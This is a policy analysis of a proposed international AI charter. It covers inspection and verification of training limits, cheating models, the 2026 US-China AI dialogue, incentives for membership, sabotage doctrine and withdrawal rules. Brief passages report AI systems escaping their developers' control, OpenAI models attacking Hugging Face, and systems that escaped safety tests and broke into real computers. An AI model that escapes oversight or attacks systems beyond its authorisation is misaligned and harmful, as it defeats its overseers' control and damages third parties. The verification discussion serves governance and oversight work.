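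If a charter required a human decision before certain attacks, an army could record each decision and publish a hash of the record on the same day. Years later, a neutral body could open a random sample of the records and confirm that nobody had changed them. This would discourage armies from inventing records afterwards, but it would not show that an officer had thought about a target or that every attack had been recorded.

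### When inspectors learn too much

More thorough inspections would help with all three promises, but they would also give inspectors information unrelated to compliance. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections have to reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that the inspected state becomes easier to defeat.

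In their model, one state could arm in secret and another monitors it. In each period, a secret attempt succeeds with probability λ, and monitoring catches an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. The attempt costs k and brings a gain of G if it succeeds. S is the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance, and the cheat loses it when the attempt comes to light. Leaving aside the lower value of future gains, secret cheating doesn't pay if

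[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain minus the cost. In an invented example with S = 10, G = 30 and k = 1, monitoring must catch at least 38% of unsuccessful attempts if a secret attempt has a 20% chance of success in each period. If the chance of success rises to 30%, monitoring must catch at least 71%. States therefore need closer monitoring of technologies that a rival could develop quickly, such as AI.

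Monitoring also has an upper limit, because a monitoring state that learns enough would gain more from using the information, by attacking or by building better weapons, than from keeping the deal. If it reaches that point when monitoring catches 50% of attempts, a deal is possible in the slower case above but not in the faster one. Without this limit, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

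Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking example. It had suspended its programmes for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because it thought the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, but the great powers agreed to limit warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. These negotiations also had other problems, but the pattern fits the argument well.

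For AI, the danger of inspection depends on what inspectors need to see. Counting chips reveals relatively little, although an attacker could use a list of every large data centre to choose targets, and MIRI's agreement allows military strikes as a last resort. Inspectors who read training code see a company's most valuable methods, and those who read an army's questions to its models could learn its war plans.

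A broad duty to share would make some inspections safer. If developers already published nearly all their code, as they would under Plan A, inspectors could learn little more by reading it. A narrow duty to report test results is less risky to obey but may be riskier to verify, because inspectors would have to examine secret models and methods to check that no results were missing.

Negotiators have often restricted inspections to protect other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe describe limits on when and where inspectors could go under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Inspections under the 1987 missile treaty ended after a set period. A time limit would work poorly for AI, because companies keep making new chips and finding new algorithms, whereas old missiles stay destroyed.

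### Checking without looking

A more ambitious remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, which would in principle let a developer prove a fact about a computation mathematically without revealing anything else about it. Ansari reports that these proofs take too much computing for large training runs.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose something more practical:

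1. A device on every cable into a data centre calculates hashes of the data that pass in either direction.
2. Inspectors receive only the hashes. A splitter in the optical cable gives the owner a copy of the same signal, so the owner can see that nothing else is leaking out.
3. The owner keeps the original data.
4. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the owner sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation.
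5. Inspectors learn whether the work matched the declaration and followed the rules, but never see the data.

Inspectors wouldn't have to check many records. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96), however much data the centre handles. Neither side has to trust a processor the other controls, which matters because nobody can yet guarantee that a chip has no hidden flaw.

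This is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months, but the secure facility is a separate project. Repeating a computation exactly is also difficult, because AI chips can give slightly different results each time. The device wouldn't prevent secret work inside the data centre, though it would make getting the results out much harder. It could do nothing about undeclared data centres.

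A working system for monitoring chips would ease much of the conflict between openness and security in checking training limits. It could also help check compliance with a duty to share progress by confirming that a training run used only disclosed methods, but it couldn't detect an idea that a researcher had never run on a monitored chip. Armies would probably refuse to put it on their own networks.

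Governments can begin testing these tools without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying them first on American export controls, where officials already want to know whether chips have stayed with their buyers. That would be a useful test against smugglers, but a government determined to hide a data centre would be much more capable.

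## Would states and companies join, and would they stay?

A government will join a charter if it expects to do better inside than outside, and it may leave if that changes. Good verification makes joining more attractive because other members can't secretly break their promises. But if a country thinks it is winning, verification doesn't give it a reason to join.

### The country in the lead

On 26 September 2026, President Trump said of cooperating with China on AI, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He also refused to put "brakes" on AI and compared warnings about it to hoaxes.

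A day earlier, the White House had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because Trump was refusing to share technology or slow down, and the announcement required neither. If a Chinese model escaped from its developer and attacked American hospitals, the United States would want China to warn it, and it gives up very little by promising to do the same.

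Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks, holds a similar view. Lawder and Chiacu report that he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks. A government that believes this will probably reject any duty to share training methods, whatever it is offered in return.

The belief may be more fragile than it sounds, since a Chinese open-weight model was recently only about five months behind in hacking tests. If American officials came to think that their lead was a few months and shrinking, a charter that froze everyone's position would appeal more to them and less to China, which would expect to be ahead soon.

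### What the dialogue has produced

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government listed a dialogue on AI with the United States as a result of the summit, but the United States issued no similar statement at the time, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The first session took place in September as part of trade talks, China's commerce ministry told reporters (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

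Both governments confirmed the arrangement after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are nearly identical. The American text uses "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI in general, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The United States promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China promised it "in November 2026". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

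Neither the U.S. nor China has explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

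The July breach of Hugging Face shows why the definition matters. OpenAI's models attacked a platform that people in many countries use, but the main victim was a private company and nobody died. The United States would not have had to call if the channel covers only attacks on the other country's infrastructure, but if it covers any model that escapes its developer's control, the United States should have called within hours, perhaps before OpenAI understood what had happened.

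On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The public results of the meeting on 19 November were thinner:

- Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).
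- Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. This appears only in Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account.
- The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.
- Bessent announced the understanding on human involvement in military decisions the next day. Neither side had explained by 28 November how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out.

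Xinhua's accounts mention neither the incident channel nor an exchange of testing practices. The two governments may have held a separate session of the dialogue in private, but neither seems to have reported one. On 24 November an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next session as due that month.

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December in Miami. So far the dialogue has produced a promise to talk about accidents, which is useful but a long way from a duty to share progress. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis comes, and by that modest standard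 the year went fairly well.

### What China says it wants

China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Its foreign ministry repeated this on 28 September when a reporter asked whether the dialogue with Washington was enough. It added that China would also keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered Shanghai as its headquarters.

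These positions suit a country that is slightly behind in AI. In a UN body, China could count on support from many developing countries that want access to AI, and an organisation in Shanghai would give it influence over the agenda. Under a duty to share progress, China would receive more than it gave, at least while American models stayed ahead.

It is harder to tell whether China would accept limits on itself. China abstained in the latest UN vote on autonomous weapons and has resisted limits on its nuclear arsenal while that arsenal is smaller than its rivals'. It also gives up little by supporting global rules as long as the United States refuses them. Only an American offer to accept inspections would show whether China would open its own data centres in return.

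### Countries that depend on other people's AI

Most governments have no leading AI developer to protect, and these governments are the keenest on international rules. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, published a joint call for control of frontier AI. As Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, they asked companies to test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess them. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

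The second request is close to a narrow sharing duty, and the third would provide the institution to run it. But nobody in the group asked developers to hand over methods or weights, and none of the three requests limits military use.

Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not. Most of the signatories therefore gave up little, since the testing rules would fall mainly on companies based elsewhere. The signatories generally have little leverage, but the Netherlands is an exception because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Britain may yet play a larger part, as its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement on AI when the country chairs the G20 group of large economies.

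At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework within a year. A year would be very fast for a treaty with inspections, since the talks on autonomous weapons have lasted 13 years, but it might be enough for a framework convention without protocols. Guterres gave his final address to the General Assembly as Secretary-General in September, so a successor would have to hold governments to the deadline.

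These countries also have a reason to be wary of a charter, because a strict limit on training would leave the existing leaders with the best models and stop anyone else from building their own. The 21 governments seem aware of this, since they want to avoid widening the gap between countries that benefit from AI and those that don't.

### Companies and their staff

A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that slowing costs each company $2 billion a year and that each values the lower risk of disaster at $4 billion. If they all slow down, each gains $2 billion overall. But a company that carries on while the others slow might gain $3 billion in new business and $3 billion in added safety. That total of $6 billion is $4 billion more than it would gain by keeping the deal. A fine of more than $4 billion would remove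 the temptation, and only governments can impose one. This is why an executive might ask for regulation and keep racing until it arrives.

This is roughly how many executives have behaved. Al Jazeera reports that in September 2026 the heads of some of the largest American technology companies agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Executives also reached an agreement on self-regulation that month. Such an agreement can spread good practices quickly, but it can't bind a company that stays out, and competition law may limit how far rivals can go in jointly delaying products. The agreement also lets opponents of a binding charter argue that binding rules are unnecessary.

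In 2026, employees of AI companies issued their own statement on pacing AI. Staff have unusual power in this industry because so few people can do frontier research. They could refuse certain projects or report violations of a charter. But many own shares in their employers, and a slowdown would probably make those shares less valuable. Governments can infer from the statement that some insiders would welcome rules, but not how many would risk their jobs to enforce them.

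A company that dislikes a charter could threaten to move to a country outside it. Researchers can move fairly easily, but a cluster of 100,000 chips needs a building, 100 megawatts of power and an export licence. This makes the threat weaker for frontier training than for most software. Lobbying the home government is likely to be more effective, particularly if that government already equates the companies' lead with national security.

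### Rewards for joining

A charter could offer members advanced chips or access to frontier models. The United States and China have already traded concessions of this kind. In the about six months before the May summit between Trump and Xi, Washington eased controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China suspended its export controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026 (DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*).

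But this reward is losing value for China, the country that matters most. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own supply. He thinks it is many years behind. If he is right, better chips might still tempt China, though American officials are reluctant to sell them.

Renting out computing power is safer for the supplier than selling chips, because a member that leaves the charter loses access at once. But rented access is a less attractive reward for the member, which has to trust that the supplier won't cut it off during an unrelated dispute. The November restrictions on rented chips will have reminded Chinese buyers of this risk.

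Rewards would probably work better on smaller countries because they have fewer alternatives. A charter could promise cheap access to models for hospitals and universities in every member country. This would bring in many members but would not bind anyone close to building a dangerous system.

### Penalties for staying out

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Export controls on AI chips could give countries a similar reason to join an AI charter.

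A simple model shows how membership could grow. Suppose joining costs a country c, and every member of the charter withholds trade worth t from each outsider. With n members, an outsider is better off joining when

n × t > c.

If c = 5 and t = 1, joining becomes worthwhile for an ordinary country once there are six members. A leading country has more to lose, so its c might be 30, and it would hold out until there were 31 members. The 21 countries that signed the September statement would be enough to attract an ordinary country but not a leading one.

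The argument for starting with a small founding coalition is that countries aren't equally important, so the right few members could matter more than a large number. A coalition that included the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could deny outsiders nearly all advanced chips. Forethought chose the nine founders in its proposal partly for this reason.

Penalties also hurt the countries that impose them. The 21 signatories could hardly punish the United States, because they depend on American AI and, in many cases, on American protection. Punishing China would risk China restricting critical minerals again. The Montreal Protocol also benefited from manufacturers' ability to develop substitutes for the banned chemicals, whereas a country that gives up frontier AI has nothing comparable to replace it with.

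If the coalition included the United States but excluded China, its penalties would be strong. But China would see the charter as a way to hold it back and would spend more on its own chips until the penalties stopped working. Founders could reduce this danger by writing down in advance what outsiders must do to join, and by applying the same limits to themselves.

A coalition strong enough to force others to comply could also abuse its power. Its central body might know the location of every large data centre, decide who may train a powerful model, and authorise sanctions or even force. Anyone who took control of that body could more easily dominate everyone else, which is one of the dangers a charter is meant to prevent. MIRI's draft gives two governments a veto over nearly everything, and Forethought's gives the United States 52% of the vote.

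Drafters could divide the powers, so that one body inspects, another judges violations and member governments impose the penalties. Terms of office could be short and decisions public. But every extra check slows the response to a real violation, and MIRI's short deadlines suggest that it expects emergencies. It doesn't seem possible to make such a body both very fast and very hard to abuse.

### Sabotage and crises

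Governments might hold back even without a charter if each could destroy the other's most dangerous projects. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang named this idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw its rival heading for AI dominance would sabotage the project, first by hacking and if necessary by attacking data centres. Each state would expect this response, so neither would try for dominance.

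The threat of sabotage could help a charter by making the alternative to agreement look worse, but it has serious weaknesses. A rival can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about, so the threat encourages secrecy. An attack on the building where a model was trained wouldn't destroy copies of its weights stored elsewhere. And nobody has defined the point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack, so a government could mistake a large commercial training run for a bid for dominance and start a war over it. A charter with an agreed limit would at least give both sides the same threshold to monitor.

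A crisis could also change governments' minds quickly. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. By September governments had adopted a convention requiring states to notify others of nuclear accidents whose radiation could harm people across a border, and it took effect in October.

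The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is probably the best precedent for a binding duty to report AI incidents. Governments accepted it because radioactive fallout crosses borders and because a warning doesn't help anyone build a reactor. But even after Chernobyl, they left each state free to decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

Relying on a crisis is still a poor plan. An accident serious enough to persuade everyone might kill many people or be impossible to stop. Governments could also draw the wrong lesson and put their AI projects under military secrecy. The events of 2026 suggest that smaller incidents have little effect. The 21 countries cited AI systems that had escaped safety tests and broken into real computers, but the leading powers responded only with a channel for alerts.

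### Getting a charter into force

A charter would be easier to sign than to ratify. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can always block it. President Clinton signed the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. The treaty can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not.

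Drafters of an AI charter would have to decide which countries must ratify it before it takes effect. If they required both the United States and China, either could block it indefinitely. If they required neither, the charter could end up binding thirty countries that had no plans to build dangerous AI, while the two leading developers remained free to continue. The drafters could instead let the administrative parts, such as incident reporting and a technical secretariat, start early and delay the limits on training until both the United States and China had ratified. Early members would then lose little if those two countries never joined.

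A president could avoid the need for Senate approval by making a political commitment, as with the incident channel, but the next president could drop it just as easily.

### Getting out

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave after three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 2003 it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained, and left almost immediately. A carefully drafted AI charter would state that suspending a withdrawal restarts the notice period.

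MIRI's draft requires a year's notice of withdrawal. Once that year ended, a country with 100,000 H100 chips could pass MIRI's training cap within a day. The 1946 nuclear plan relied on a delay of two or three years between a country seizing a power station's fuel and building its first few bombs. With AI, other governments would have to respond during the notice period, while inspectors were still in the country.

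A charter could lengthen the delay by requiring a new digital licence for each chip every month and issuing licences only to members. The chips of a country that left would soon stop working. This scheme would need secure chips that don't yet exist, and few governments would build their economy on machines that foreigners could switch off. Members could instead pay a large deposit that they would lose by leaving. That would deter a country with ordinary complaints, but not one that expected to gain a decisive lead.

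If the charter forbade withdrawal, cautious governments would probably refuse to join. A clear exit process also gives other members warning that a state is leaving, whereas a state with no legal way to leave may stay and cheat.

### When should the limits loosen?

Parties may also leave because a limit has outlived its purpose. Waiting another year delays new medicines and other benefits, worth B. If the extra year of safety research lowers the probability of disaster by d, and a disaster would cost L, waiting is worthwhile as long as

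d × L > B.

Suppose a government thinks a disaster would be 200 times as bad as a year's delay. Waiting another year is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of disaster by more than half a percentage point. If research cuts the risk by two points in the first year, one in the second, half a point in the third and a quarter in the fourth, the government should wait two years and would be indifferent about a third. It would wait three years if it thought a disaster would be 400 times as bad as a year's delay, and only one year if it thought 80 times as bad.

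These governments would want to lift the limit at different times even if they all acted honestly on the same evidence. Under a consensus rule, the date then depends on what happens when they disagree. If the limit lasts until everyone agrees to lift it, the most cautious government sets the date, but if it expires unless everyone agrees to renew it, the least cautious one does. MIRI's draft keeps the limit until the United States and China both agree to lift it. That is safer in principle, but an impatient party could leave, and the least cautious government would then set the date.

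A charter could lower the pressure to leave by raising the limit in steps, each tied to a test the parties had agreed on beforehand. They would still argue about whether a model had passed, but a country waiting for the next step has more reason to stay than one under an indefinite limit.

### Should governments try at all?

Opponents of a binding charter can use these facts to make a strong case. The United States, which would give up the most, has said it won't share or slow down, and two-thirds of its Senate would have to agree to the charter. China's support is untested. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't reliably detect a hidden algorithm or a forbidden military use. A charter might therefore restrain only honest countries, which would be worse than having no charter if dishonest ones then gained a lead. Giving the central body enough power to catch every violator would create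 something that a future government could use to dominate the others.

A charter could also cause less obvious harms. Years of negotiation could give governments an excuse to postpone national laws. The public might feel protected when it wasn't. A treaty written around today's training methods could be obsolete by the time enough states had ratified it, and any large member could block an update.

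The usual reply is that governments can begin with partial agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. That summer they also agreed to ban most nuclear tests. In 1971 they promised to warn each other of accidents with nuclear weapons, and in 1972 they signed their first limits on long-range missiles. None of these agreements required either side to reveal how it built its bombs. But they took nine years, and both arsenals grew in the meantime.

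The incident channel could become the first step for AI if the governments agreed on what triggers it. Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposes that the next talks cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because alerts work only after something has gone wrong. The 21 countries have also asked for testing before release, and Bessent plans to exchange testing practices, so this looks like the most promising subject for further talks.

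The reply works well against the claim that agreement is impossible, but less well against the claim that agreement could do harm, because a partial deal can stall at a point where it makes matters worse. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a moderate amount of transparency can make it harder for rivals to stop than either less or more. Negotiators can limit this danger by choosing first steps that would be worth having even if nothing followed. A prompt warning about an escaped model would qualify, but regular reports on how far each side's best model has advanced probably wouldn't unless both sides have also agreed to slow down.
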